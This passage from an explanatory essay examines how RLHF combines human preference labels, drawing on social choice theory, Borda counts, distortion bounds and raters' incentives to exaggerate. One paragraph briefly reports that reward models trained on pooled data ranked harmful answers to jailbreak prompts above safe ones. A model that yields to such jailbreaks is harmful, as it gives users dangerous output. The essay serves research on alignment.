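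The formula is another weak point. Suppose the chance of choosing an answer is its utility divided by the sum of the two utilities. An answer worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.1 in 90% of comparisons, and so does an answer worth 0.009 against one worth 0.001. The choice rates give the ratio of the utilities on each prompt but not their scale, which the developer needs to weigh one prompt against another. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss under this formula grows in proportion to the number of capabilities. In their main theorem, which keeps the total utility on each prompt the same, it grows more slowly, with the square root of that number. A standard reward model would fit these choices perfectly by learning the logarithm of each utility, so a good fit is no evidence that reward gaps measure differences in utility.

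Choice rates also depend on how easy a comparison is. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) models how consistently people choose as a function of both the difference in value between the options and how much people must weigh advantages against disadvantages. A comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, however small its advantage. In the paper's experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on repeated problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest.

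This explains why raters would reject a trivial spelling error as consistently as dangerous medical advice, since correcting a misspelled word has no drawback. Choice rates can also make a large difference look small. Si gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in cost, doctors and coverage. People may choose between them inconsistently because the plans are hard to compare, even though one is much better for them. Si's analysis suggests that researchers can mistake differences between people for difficulty in comparing options, while Shubatt and Yang find that such differences cannot fully explain their results. Either explanation weakens the case for inferring strength of preference from choice rates.

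Even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, it would measure large gaps between answers badly. A choice rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6, 99.9% to 6.9, and 99.99% to 9.2. To tell the last two apart, a developer has to distinguish one slip in a thousand from one in ten thousand. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical error matters 500 times as much as the spelling error. If raters reject the spelling error 99% of the time, the gap for the medical error would have to be 2,300, and no developer could collect enough comparisons to see a rater choose the dangerous answer.

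*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem to the flat ends of the logistic curve, where a small error in the choice rate becomes an exponentially larger error in the score. Its method compares new answers with progressively better ones instead of always using the same weak answer. Five steps that each produce an 88% choice rate add up to a gap of 10, which a direct comparison could hardly measure. The method can therefore find good answers without an exponential number of comparisons. It does not help with the spelling error, where the choice rate is high for a reason unrelated to value.

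### Supplying the missing weights another way

The theorems show that binary labels can fail, but not that they usually do. Suppose a developer tests two models on 1,000 prompts, of which 990 are ordinary, with stakes of 1, and 10 are critical, with stakes of 100. If model B wins 60% of each kind, it wins 594 ordinary prompts and 6 critical ones. It then leads by 600 to 400 on the count and by 1,194 to 796 on total value, so the count picks the better model. If model B wins the same 594 ordinary prompts but only 2 critical ones, it still leads the count by 596 to 404, but model A is better on total value by 1,196 to 794. Binary labels mislead when the model that wins more often tends to lose where the stakes are high. That could happen if training rewards polish at the expense of accuracy. Whether it does depends on the particular models and data, so no theorem can settle it.

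A developer who knows which prompts have high stakes can also supply that information directly. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, weighting the medical prompt at 500 and the other two at 1 each leads to the right model without strength labels. This doesn't contradict their theorem, which covers methods that use only binary labels, because the weights are themselves cardinal information, supplied by the developer instead of the raters. The developer seems a reasonable source for the weights, since Whitfill and Slocum are concerned with the developer's own preferences. A developer might also set a few dozen weights more consistently than raters could grade thousands of pairs.

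Developers can apply such weights through sampling, but the effect depends on the stage of training. Showing the language model more medical prompts in the last stage of RLHF increases their share of the average reward. Repeating medical comparisons when training the reward model may make it more accurate on medical prompts, but doesn't train it to score the answers further apart. If raters choose one kind of answer 62% of the time, copying all of their labels ten times leaves the rate at 62% and the best-fitting gap between scores at about 0.5.

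Instructions to raters affect only which answer they choose within a pair. A developer can tell raters to choose the safer answer whatever its style, or, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, not to penalize backtracking even when it is unnecessary. In the three-prompt example, an instruction to favor C would correct the outcome, but the developer would have to know in advance that C is the capability to favor, which is supposed to be learned through training. Instructions also don't help with trade-offs between prompts, because a win on a medical prompt still counts the same as a win on a matter of style.

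Training separate reward models for safety and helpfulness gives a developer more control. The developer can require a minimum safety score or decide how much helpfulness to give up for a unit of safety. Either way, the developer sets the trade-off between the two categories. Trade-offs within each category remain, and if both models learned from binary labels, it is still unclear what a unit of each score means.

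Any weight on a whole prompt is limited because it enlarges every difference between the answers equally. A question about dosage might get three answers: one correct and friendly, one correct but curt, and one dangerous. A weight of 500 on medical prompts makes the dangerous error count for more, but it also makes friendliness count 500 times as much as it does on unweighted prompts. To avoid that, the developer needs to know that the step from dangerous to curt is much larger than the step from curt to friendly. A rater could provide this information by grading how strongly they prefer one answer to the other in each pair.

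A binary question can also provide this information if it compares something other than two answers to one prompt. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices between lotteries (gambles over outcomes) determine a reward function, except for its overall scale and changes that do not affect which policy is best. For example, a rater could choose between the curt answer for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the friendly answer and a 10% chance of the dangerous one. A rater who turns down the gamble values the step from dangerous to curt more than nine times as much as the step from curt to friendly.

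## Theory for many raters: should strong preferences count for more?

A developer who collects feedback from many raters has to decide how to combine their preferences when they disagree. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers. Eighty of them prefer answer A by 1 point, and twenty prefer answer B by 10 points. Binary labels favor A by 80 to 20, but the sum of the strengths favors B by 200 to 80. More data from similar raters would not change either result, so the developer has to choose between the two ways of counting. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, addressed this choice long before language models existed.

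### Rankings, strengths and a common unit

The field's most famous result concerns rankings. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow set out conditions that a method for combining individual rankings into a group ranking should meet. Condensed from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, they are:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and consistent, so a group that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.
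- If everyone prefers A to B, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two, whatever they think of C. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting, for example, can produce an inconsistent ranking. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

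With only two options this can't happen, and majority voting has a strong defense. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that gives a result for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and never hurts an option for gaining votes, while breaking any tie in favor of an option that gains one. By these standards, A should win. But May's theorem assumes that a vote only names a side, so it can't settle whether to also ask raters how strong their preferences are.

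Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", so he saw no sense in asking whether B's supporters gain more than A's supporters lose. The economist Amartya Sen and others concluded that rankings carry too little information to combine people's preferences well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* repeats a remark that the theorem is about "trying to do too much with too little information".

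Recording strengths is not enough by itself, though. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when everyone's preferences have measurable strengths but different people's strengths have no common unit. Without a common unit, we could divide all the minority's numbers by ten, as if converting millimeters to centimeters, and lose no information. Everyone's strength would then be 1, and the sum would favor A by 80 to 20. A method that must give the same result before and after the conversion can't rely on the sum.

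If the units are comparable, we can add up everyone's utility and pick the option with the largest total. This utilitarian sum meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for utilities. It needs differences in utility to be comparable between raters, but not levels, so a rater who scores two answers 0 and 10 has the same effect as one who scores them 90 and 100. We can also describe the sum as a weighted vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. If each of the eighty has a weight of 1 and each of the twenty has a weight of 10, the twenty win by 200 to 80.

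A developer who records strength does not have to add up the raters' utilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The sums are equal, but multiplying the utilities favors the first answer (for two raters, by 4 to 3), and so does considering only the worst-off person. These rules also need comparable information, which binary labels do not supply.

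### How much strength noisy choices carry

The 80 to 20 result assumes that raters always choose the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a preference of 1 point chooses the preferred answer 73% of the time, and a rater with a preference of 10 points almost always does. A still wins, but its share falls from 80% to 80% × 73% = 58%, because the majority sometimes chooses B and the minority almost never chooses A.

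With a more even split, the same noise changes the winner. If 55 raters prefer A by 1 point and 45 prefer B by 10, raters choose A in only 40% of comparisons, although most of them prefer it. The sum also favors B, by 450 to 55. Noisy choices carry some information about strength, and in this case it is enough to make the most frequent choice match the sum.

Noisy labels carry less and less information about strength as preferences get stronger, because the logistic curve flattens. We can measure a rater's influence by how far their choice rate is from 50%. A preference of 1 point moves the rate by 23 percentage points and a preference of 10 points moves it by 50, so a preference ten times as strong has just over twice the influence. A preference of 1,000 points has almost no more influence than one of 10. If the majority prefers A by 1 point and the minority prefers B by 10, A wins on noisy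 labels when the majority is larger than about 68%, but wins on the sum of preferences only when the majority is larger than about 91%.

The problem would go away if choice rates rose in a straight line with strength of preference. Suppose each point of preference raised the choice rate by 5 percentage points above 50%. The majority would choose A 55% of the time and the minority would never choose it, so A would get 44% of the choices and B would win. A would fall 6 percentage points short of 50%, which is 5 times B's average advantage of 1.2 points per rater. Unless the line is straight, two populations can have the same choice rates but different average utilities. Halpern and colleagues explain that choice rates alone therefore can't reliably identify the answer with the higher average utility, even with just two answers and unlimited data.

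Developers often discard the choice rates as well. According to Halpern and colleagues, when several raters label the same pair, many prominent projects keep only the majority's choice for training. A pair that split 58 to 42 then looks the same as one that split 98 to 2.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that a reward model trained on everyone's labels together settles these disagreements by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer to the same prompt. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

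The upward and downward pushes on each score balance when the share of comparisons that the model predicts an answer will win equals the share it actually wins. This is the best fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the order of the scores must match the order of the actual shares. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

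Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that uses feedback from its customers to train a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The chatbot could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly prefer to read about something else, while the low-income students need the information to see how they could afford college. The reward model learns that mentioning the grant is bad, and the chatbot stops doing it. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, we can read this as the same example, where answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it.

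Training on actual utilities would give a different result. Suppose raters could report their true utilities, and the developer fitted scores by least squares, choosing the scores with the smallest total squared error. The fitted score would be the average utility, because at the best fit the distances to the reports above and below add up to the same amount. For B's advantage over A, eighty raters report −1 and twenty report +10. The best fit is 1.2, which is 2.2 above each of the eighty reports and 8.8 below each of the twenty, for a total of 176 on either side. Each report pulls the fit toward itself with a force proportional to its distance, whereas under the Bradley–Terry loss no label's force exceeds 1.

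Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters always choose the answer they prefer, a Borda count averages an answer's percentile across raters, whereas least squares averages its utility. If a rater prefers an answer to 90% of the alternatives, it counts as 0.9, whether the rater likes it slightly more than those alternatives or vastly more. Extreme utilities therefore count for less than they do under least squares.

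The two methods rank the answers in the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That is plausible when raters are just a little careless. It is false for the grant, because opinions vary far more about the answer that mentions it than about an answer that doesn't.

Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 51 raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins by 51 to 49 on both labels and the sum. Now add C, a copy of B with one misspelled word that everyone notices but hardly anyone minds. The 51 rank the answers A, B, C and the 49 rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B gets 149 points and A gets 102. B now wins because every rater ranks it above C. If the mistake were bad enough for the 49 to put C below A, A would win by 151 to 149. The winner would change even though nobody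 had changed their mind about A and B, which breaks Arrow's independence condition.

Language models routinely produce near-identical answers, so this is a practical concern. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates, along with a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The correction requires the developer to decide when two answers count as close. It also doesn't help with the original example of twenty raters, which has no duplicates.

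One attraction of Borda count is that it tends to favor an answer most people find acceptable over one with narrower but more intense support, and it marks down answers that divide raters. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers. Either way, the developer gets this tendency by default through the choice of loss function.

Real reward models follow the theorem only approximately, because they can't give every answer a separate score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It proves that training such a model with the usual loss can give an answer a lower score than another that every rater likes less. This can happen because the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may get a unanimous one wrong. Large neural networks are more flexible, so the result doesn't show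 how current reward models behave.

Some evidence from real data suggests that pooling matters. Anthropic's 2022 dataset contains comparisons on helpfulness and comparisons on harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include which standard the rater applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for the model trained on helpfulness and 25.1% for the one trained on both. They take this to show that combining conflicting objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The experiment doesn't test whether recording strength would have helped. It might not have, because the raters in each half could have reported strong preferences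 by their own standard, leaving the conflict as it was.

### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much these methods can lose in the worst case. Like Zhao and colleagues, they measure the loss by distortion, but they average over raters instead of prompts. A distortion of 2 means that raters get half the average utility they could have had.

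Their bounds depend on a number β, which describes how decisively raters choose. (It is unrelated to the β in DPO.) In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a rater's chance of choosing one answer over another is the logistic function of β times the difference in utility. β is 4.6 if raters choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, and 6.9 if they do so 0.1% of the time.

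Dividing the running example's points by ten and setting β to 10 fits it to this scale. The majority values A at 0.1 and B at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. A's average utility is 0.08 and B's is 0.2, so a method that picks A falls short of the best average utility by a factor of 2.5. If β were 1 with the same utilities, raters would make many more mistakes and would choose A in only 47% of comparisons, so B would win, which is the better outcome. As with a single judge, more mistakes can make binary labels more informative about strength.

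Some loss is unavoidable when each rater makes one comparison. Suppose that 684 raters prefer A by 1 point and 316 prefer B by 10. Raters choose each answer half the time, although B leads by 3,160 points to 684 in total. Now add many more answers that every rater values exactly as much as A. Raters are indifferent among these, and B wins half its comparisons against each, so every pair splits evenly. No method can then do better than guess which answer is B, and with enough answers the guess is almost always wrong. The loss here is a factor of 4.6. If the majority is larger and its preference weaker, the factor approaches 5, which is the general limit for β = 10.

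The formula for this limit is

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 unless β is small. The table shows what it gives for raters with a 1% error rate, with and without a limit on how far training may move the model from where it started.

| Method | Worst-case distortion, no limit on drift | Worst-case distortion, limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
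| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It looks for a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model that training could produce. If majority preferences form a cycle, as in the example with three raters, the model gives each of the answers some of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method with the same data has a better worst case. They call the bound of 2.34 quite reasonable, and it guarantees raters at least 43% of the best possible average. But raters surely reject an answer such as "#NAME?" more than 99% of the time, and at 99.9% the bound rises to 3.46.

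Because raters' choices are noisy, none of these bounds grows with the number of possible answers, unlike the bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for a judge who never makes mistakes. If each rater makes two or more comparisons, a method that links the same person's choices might beat the limit. RLHF and Nash learning can't, because they rarely pick an answer that loses to every other answer, and the limit still applies to any such method.

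RLHF does so badly in the last column because it learns scores from one set of comparisons and may have to use them for another. Suppose β is 10 and a prompt has a popular answer, a mediocre one and a niche one. All but one in 4,000 raters value them at 1, 0.1 and 0. The rest value the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly every comparison includes the popular answer. In a million comparisons each against the popular answer, the niche answer wins about 295 and the mediocre one about 248, because majority raters choose the worse answer by mistake less often than an unusual rater appears. RLHF therefore gives the niche answer a higher score than the mediocre one.

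That does no harm if the model can give the popular answer. But if the starting model almost never gives it, and training has to stay close to the starting model, the choice is between the other two. RLHF picks the niche answer, whose average utility is 0.00025, 400 times lower than the mediocre answer's 0.1. Nash learning would use a direct comparison of the two, in which raters choose the mediocre one 73% of the time. The example is contrived, and it needs raters to compare answers that the starting model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

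The bounds for the case without a drift limit also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank AI models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' choices. The top-ranked model may be considerably less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

A better rule for binary data therefore removes part of the loss. With the misspelled copy, Nash learning picks A because A beats both other answers by 51 to 49, and A also has the highest total. In the original example, with 80 raters against 20, Nash learning uses only the 58% and picks A, as RLHF does. The labels don't record how strong the minority's preference is, and no rule for counting them can recover it. Brodkey and Tamez (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, add that Nash learning's guarantee covers the average over all users but not subgroups. Low-income students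 could therefore get nothing from the chatbot while the overall guarantee holds.

### Whether one person's ten is another's ten

The case for B depends on adding up points from different people, but one rater's 10 may not mean the same as another's. Some people use the ends of a scale freely and others avoid them. If the twenty raters in the minority exaggerate without knowing it, so that their 10 corresponds to the others' 3, the corrected totals favor A by 80 to 60.

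A rough comparison can be enough. B has the higher total as long as the minority's points are worth at least 0.4 of the majority's, and someone confident of that can support B without believing in a precise common unit. If the totals were 100 and 80, a small difference in how people use the scale could reverse the result, so the sum would deserve little trust.

How well we can compare different people's preferences also depends on what the numbers are supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that comparisons are harder to justify if utility means pleasure, which only the person concerned can experience, than if it means something more objective, such as resources. Low-income students' stake in the grant is easier to compare, because an outsider can see that losing thousands of dollars in aid matters more than reading an irrelevant paragraph. A preference for formal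 over chatty answers is harder to compare. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that comparing utilities between people is legitimate when evaluating voting rules, contrary to the tradition Arrow followed.

Money gives everyone the same unit, but it measures wealth along with strength of preference. Suppose the eighty high-income students would each pay $1 to avoid reading about the grant. The twenty low-income students need the information badly, but they have little to spend and would each pay only $3. Adding up the dollars favors A by $80 to $60, so the method fails the people it was supposed to protect. This problem arises when a developer adds up prices from people with different incomes. It doesn't undermine Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about willingness to pay, which concerns one developer's preferences. A single person's wealth is the same on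 every prompt, so it doesn't affect that person's trade-offs.

### Whether equal votes are fairer

Even if strengths are perfectly comparable, someone could still object to counting them. In an election, a person who cares passionately gets one vote, the same as everybody else, and few people think better measurement should change that. Equal votes express the idea that nobody's opinion counts for more. They also limit what a fanatical group can obtain. If twenty raters felt strongly enough that a chatbot should insult some other group, a developer who followed the sum of preferences would let it. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use the Pell Grant to show what a Borda count misses, warn in the same paper that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

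Supporters of the sum can answer that equal votes also let a nearly indifferent majority seriously harm a minority. Democracies usually deal with this through rights and other protections outside the vote. A developer could do the same, for example with a rule that the chatbot must always mention financial aid when it is relevant. But somebody has to know about the problem to write the rule, and binary labels don't reveal it. Recording strength can show the developer where a minority cares a great deal, even if the majority still decides.

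It also matters what the raters' judgments are for. Sen distinguished voting from planning, in which a planner ranks outcomes by how good they are for people. He argued that the planner may be justified in using more than rankings, and may need to. A developer who hires contractors to find out which answers help people looks more like a planner. The contractors were not elected and may not resemble the users, so counting them equally gives the result little democratic authority. In the Pell Grant example, the majority depends on who bought the product. The argument for equal votes is stronger when a developer asks a representative sample of the public how a model should handle a contested moral or political question.

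### Putting raters on the same scale

A compromise is to rescale each rater's preference strengths so that everyone's have the same overall spread. Nobody can then gain influence by feeling, or claiming to feel, more strongly about everything. If the raters answer only one question, rescaling makes every preference equally strong, so the result is a majority vote. With several questions, rescaling preserves how strongly each rater feels about one question compared with the others, which a majority vote discards.

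Suppose the same 100 raters also compare a formal answer with a chatty one. The eighty prefer the formal answer and the twenty prefer the chatty one. The table gives two versions of how much they care. For each, it shows the result on the grant question before and after rescaling each rater's strengths to total 10 points.

| | Eighty raters: grant, tone | Twenty raters: grant, tone | Grant result, raw sum | Grant result, rescaled |
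|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twenty feel more strongly about everything | 1, 1 | 10, 10 | B, 200 to 80 | A, 400 to 100 |
| The groups care about different questions | 1, 9 | 10, 2.5 | B, 200 to 80 | B, 160 to 80 |

In the first version, everyone's strengths become 5 and 5, so the majority wins on both questions. In the second, the eighty keep their strengths of 1 on the grant and 9 on tone, while the twenty's become 8 and 2. The twenty then win on the grant by 160 to 80, and the eighty win on tone by 720 to 40, so each group wins on the question it cares about more. With noise-free binary labels, the majority would win on both questions.

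Rescaling multiplies all of a rater's preference strengths by the same number, so it preserves that rater's trade-offs. It keeps the information a developer needs according to the theory for a single judge, and discards only the differences in overall intensity between raters. A Borda count also puts raters on a common scale, because percentiles always run from 0 to 1, but it loses the differences between prompts.

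Sometimes, though, some raters really do have stronger preferences overall. Low-income students may depend on the chatbot for every part of their applications, while the others have parents and paid advisers to ask. Rescaling would treat both groups as having the same total at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar proposal, which sets everyone's scale by their most and least preferred outcomes, and objects that some tastes cost more to satisfy than others. Someone content with cheap food and someone content only with caviar would both count as fully satisfied at the top of their scales, and it's not obvious that treating these as equal is fair.

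The result on one question now also depends on how strongly raters feel about the others. In the table, the eighty and the twenty each keep the same preference about the grant in both versions, but the winner changes with how much they care about tone. This again violates Arrow's independence condition, and it gives raters a reason to understate some preferences to save weight for the rest.

Rescaling also creates a practical difficulty, because raters usually see different prompts. A rater who saw only trivial pairs would report weak preferences, and rescaling would inflate them to match those of a rater who judged medical advice. A developer could avoid this by having everyone grade the same few dozen pairs and setting each rater's scale from those, though this would duplicate some work.

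## Exaggeration: what raters could gain by overstating their preferences

If stronger preferences count for more, raters have a reason to overstate them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Their honest scores are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. The rater who favors a 3 expects the others to score higher, so reports 0 instead. The average falls to 4, which is closer to what this rater wanted. If the developer used the median (the middle score), the false report would not change the result, because the median of 0, 6 and 6 is still 6.

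Raters have a reason to exaggerate when a developer adds up the preferences of several people who want different things. A developer who trains a model only on their own preferences has no reason to, since false labels would give them a model they like less.

### When only some raters exaggerate

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B on a scale from +3 (A is much better) to −3 (B is much better), and the average decides the winner. Two slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B.

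| | Raters who prefer A | Rater who prefers B | Average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | +1, +1 | −1 | +0.33 | A |
| Only B's supporter exaggerates | +1, +1 | −3 | −0.33 | B |
| Everyone exaggerates | +3, +3 | −3 | +1 | A |

When everyone exaggerates, a grade shows only which answer the rater prefers, and the average picks the same winner as a majority vote. The effort of collecting grades is wasted, but the result is no worse than if the developer had asked for binary labels.

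The harm is greatest when only some raters exaggerate. In the middle row, B wins even though most raters prefer A and A would have the larger total if everyone reported their strengths honestly. A's supporters can reverse this only by exaggerating too, so a few dishonest raters give the honest ones a reason to exaggerate.

A short scale limits how much one rater can gain by exaggerating. Here, a rater can at most triple the weight of a slight preference. Raters who can name any price or number have no such limit.

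The gain from exaggerating also depends on how the developer processes the grades. Under the filter Meta used for Llama 3, a rater who marked every preference as "better" or "significantly better" would get all of their labels into the training data, while an honest rater would have some filtered out. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest grades is harder to exploit. If four raters give +1, +1, +2 and +2 and a fifth gives −3, the rule drops the −3.

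With two answers, a rater who prefers B can report −3 without knowing anything about the other raters, because a lower number never hurts B. With three answers, the best way to exaggerate depends on which answers are likely to win. Suppose a rater's honest scores for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0. If A and B are the front-runners, scoring B at 0 helps A most. If B and C are the front-runners, scoring B at 10 helps B most against C. In either case, the rater does best by using only the two ends of the scale. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, likewise expect a strategic user who rates AI answers from 0 to 10 to give a 0 or a 10, to pull the overall rating as far as possible toward their own view.

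### Why no general rule rewards honesty

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by reporting a false preference. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when at least three options can win, a rule that doesn't use chance is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favorite. Gibbard's version covers grades and scores as well as rankings, so it applies however graded labels are combined. He later extended the result to rules that use chance, which are strategyproof only if they amount to a lottery between dictatorships and rules that consider just two fixed options.

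The theorem assumes that voters might have any preferences. A rule can avoid rewarding exaggeration if their preferences follow a known pattern, which is why the median worked in the example with scores of 3, 6 and 6. Conitzer and colleagues cite a 1980 result by the economist Hervé Moulin, which applies when each rater only wants the final score to be as close as possible to their own. If the honest scores are 3, 5 and 8, the median is 5. The rater at 3 would like a lower result, but reporting any score below 5 leaves the median at 5, and reporting one above 5 raises it.

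That condition is doubtful when the scores decide which of several answers wins. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves a 3, the other two raters give it a 2 and a 6, and the first rater prefers a rival answer with a median of 2.5. If the rater reports 3, the answer's median is 3 and the rival loses. If the rater reports 0, the median falls to 2 and the rival wins. Because this rater wants the rival to win more than they want the score to be accurate, they gain by exaggerating even when the median is used.

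A developer could instead take the median of graded comparisons between two answers. In the table above, the median grade is +1 whether B's supporter reports −1 or −3. But the median is positive whenever most raters prefer A, however strongly the rest prefer B, so the winner is the same as in a majority vote. The developer does still learn the middle rater's grade.

### Binary labels can be manipulated too

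A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because a vote can only help the option it is cast for. This no longer holds when a developer pools binary labels on many answers to fit a single set of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters then have an incentive to misreport their preferences, because pooled labels follow a Borda count.

Take the earlier example in which 51 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, with C a misspelled copy of B. B wins with 149 points to A's 102 and C's 49. If all of A's supporters claim to prefer the misspelled copy to the original, B drops to 98, C rises to 100, and A wins with 102. A's supporters can change the winner this way even though every label is binary and they lie only about B and C.

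This lie is harder to carry out than exaggerating a grade. At least 48 of the 51 have to take part, and they need to know that B is the answer to beat. They also come within two points of making the misspelled answer win. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters may have less incentive to lie if they don't know how others will vote or which rule the developer will use, but that developers often can't rely on this ignorance, just as they can't rely on keeping a computer secure by hiding how it works. Ignorance protects even less against exaggeration on a graded scale, because a rater can press the last button without knowing anything about the others.

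Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify a case in which pooled binary labels are strategyproof. In their model, the AI system faces the same kinds of two-way choices that raters judged in training, and a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each choice. They prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each choice by a vote on direction alone and an extra vote never hurts the side it supports, because a false vote on one choice can't improve the outcome of another. They also show that standard RLHF becomes a rule of this type when raters always choose the answer they prefer. A language model that writes one answer from countless possibilities looks more like the Borda example, since the label on one pair affects the scores of answers in other pairs.

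Recording only which answer raters prefer, and not how strongly, can lead to poor outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule that settles each question by picking a rater at random and following that person's choice. The rule is strategyproof, meaning raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, but its worst-case distortion has no upper limit. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

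They then looked for that pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, the last from 2,387 raters. The pattern was not common, and the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable utility. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how much they cared. This is encouraging for binary labels, but the researchers estimated the strength of preferences by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's binary choices. Choice rates flatten out when preferences are strong, so the estimates could miss the intensity that would make the rule fail.

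### What one strategic rater can do

Some methods fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels and then maximize the average, so that minority preferences aren't lost when labels are pooled. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can exaggerate under such a method even though they give only binary labels. The method infers how strongly raters prefer an answer from how consistently they choose it. A rater with a mild preference would honestly choose the answer they prefer perhaps 62% of the time, and can fake a strong preference by choosing it every time.

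One of their examples has two raters and two answers. To make it concrete, suppose one rater values only humor and the other only detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and answer B scores 0.75 on humor and 0 on detail. A is worth 0.5 to each rater, for a total of 1, and B is worth 0.75 to the humor lover and nothing to the other, so the method picks A. Now suppose the humor lover labels answers as if they disliked detail as much as they like humor. A appears to be worth nothing to them, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method picks B. The lie raises the humor lover's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the true total from 1 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie defeats a method that maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater, because the liar can pose as that rater.

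Exaggeration can do far more damage. Suppose ten raters each value A at 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also has an unusual layout that nobody cares about. The eleventh rater pretends to love the layout and reports that B is worth slightly more than 10. The method then picks B, and the true total value falls from 10 to 0.01. This works only if the method accepts a claim as strong as the other ten raters' preferences combined. Capping each rater's claims at 1 would block the lie, but it would also block an honest report from someone with ten times as much at stake.

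Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method can produce a result k times worse than the best one. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose nine of ten raters value A at 1 and B at nearly 0, while the tenth values B at 1 and A at 0.99. If the method is a dictatorship that follows the tenth rater, it picks B, although A is worth almost 10 in total and B about 1. This is a worst-case bound and doesn't describe typical preferences, but it means that no strategyproof method can always come close to the best total.

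Their proposal avoids the bound by making further assumptions. The method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of an answer, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the model that does best by those medians, with some caution where the estimates are uncertain. It is approximately strategyproof, meaning a rater can gain only a little by lying. Quadrupling the number of pairs each rater labels roughly halves the limit on this gain. The proof assumes that every rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that each rater's labels cover the possible models well, and that training can adjust each feature without affecting the others.

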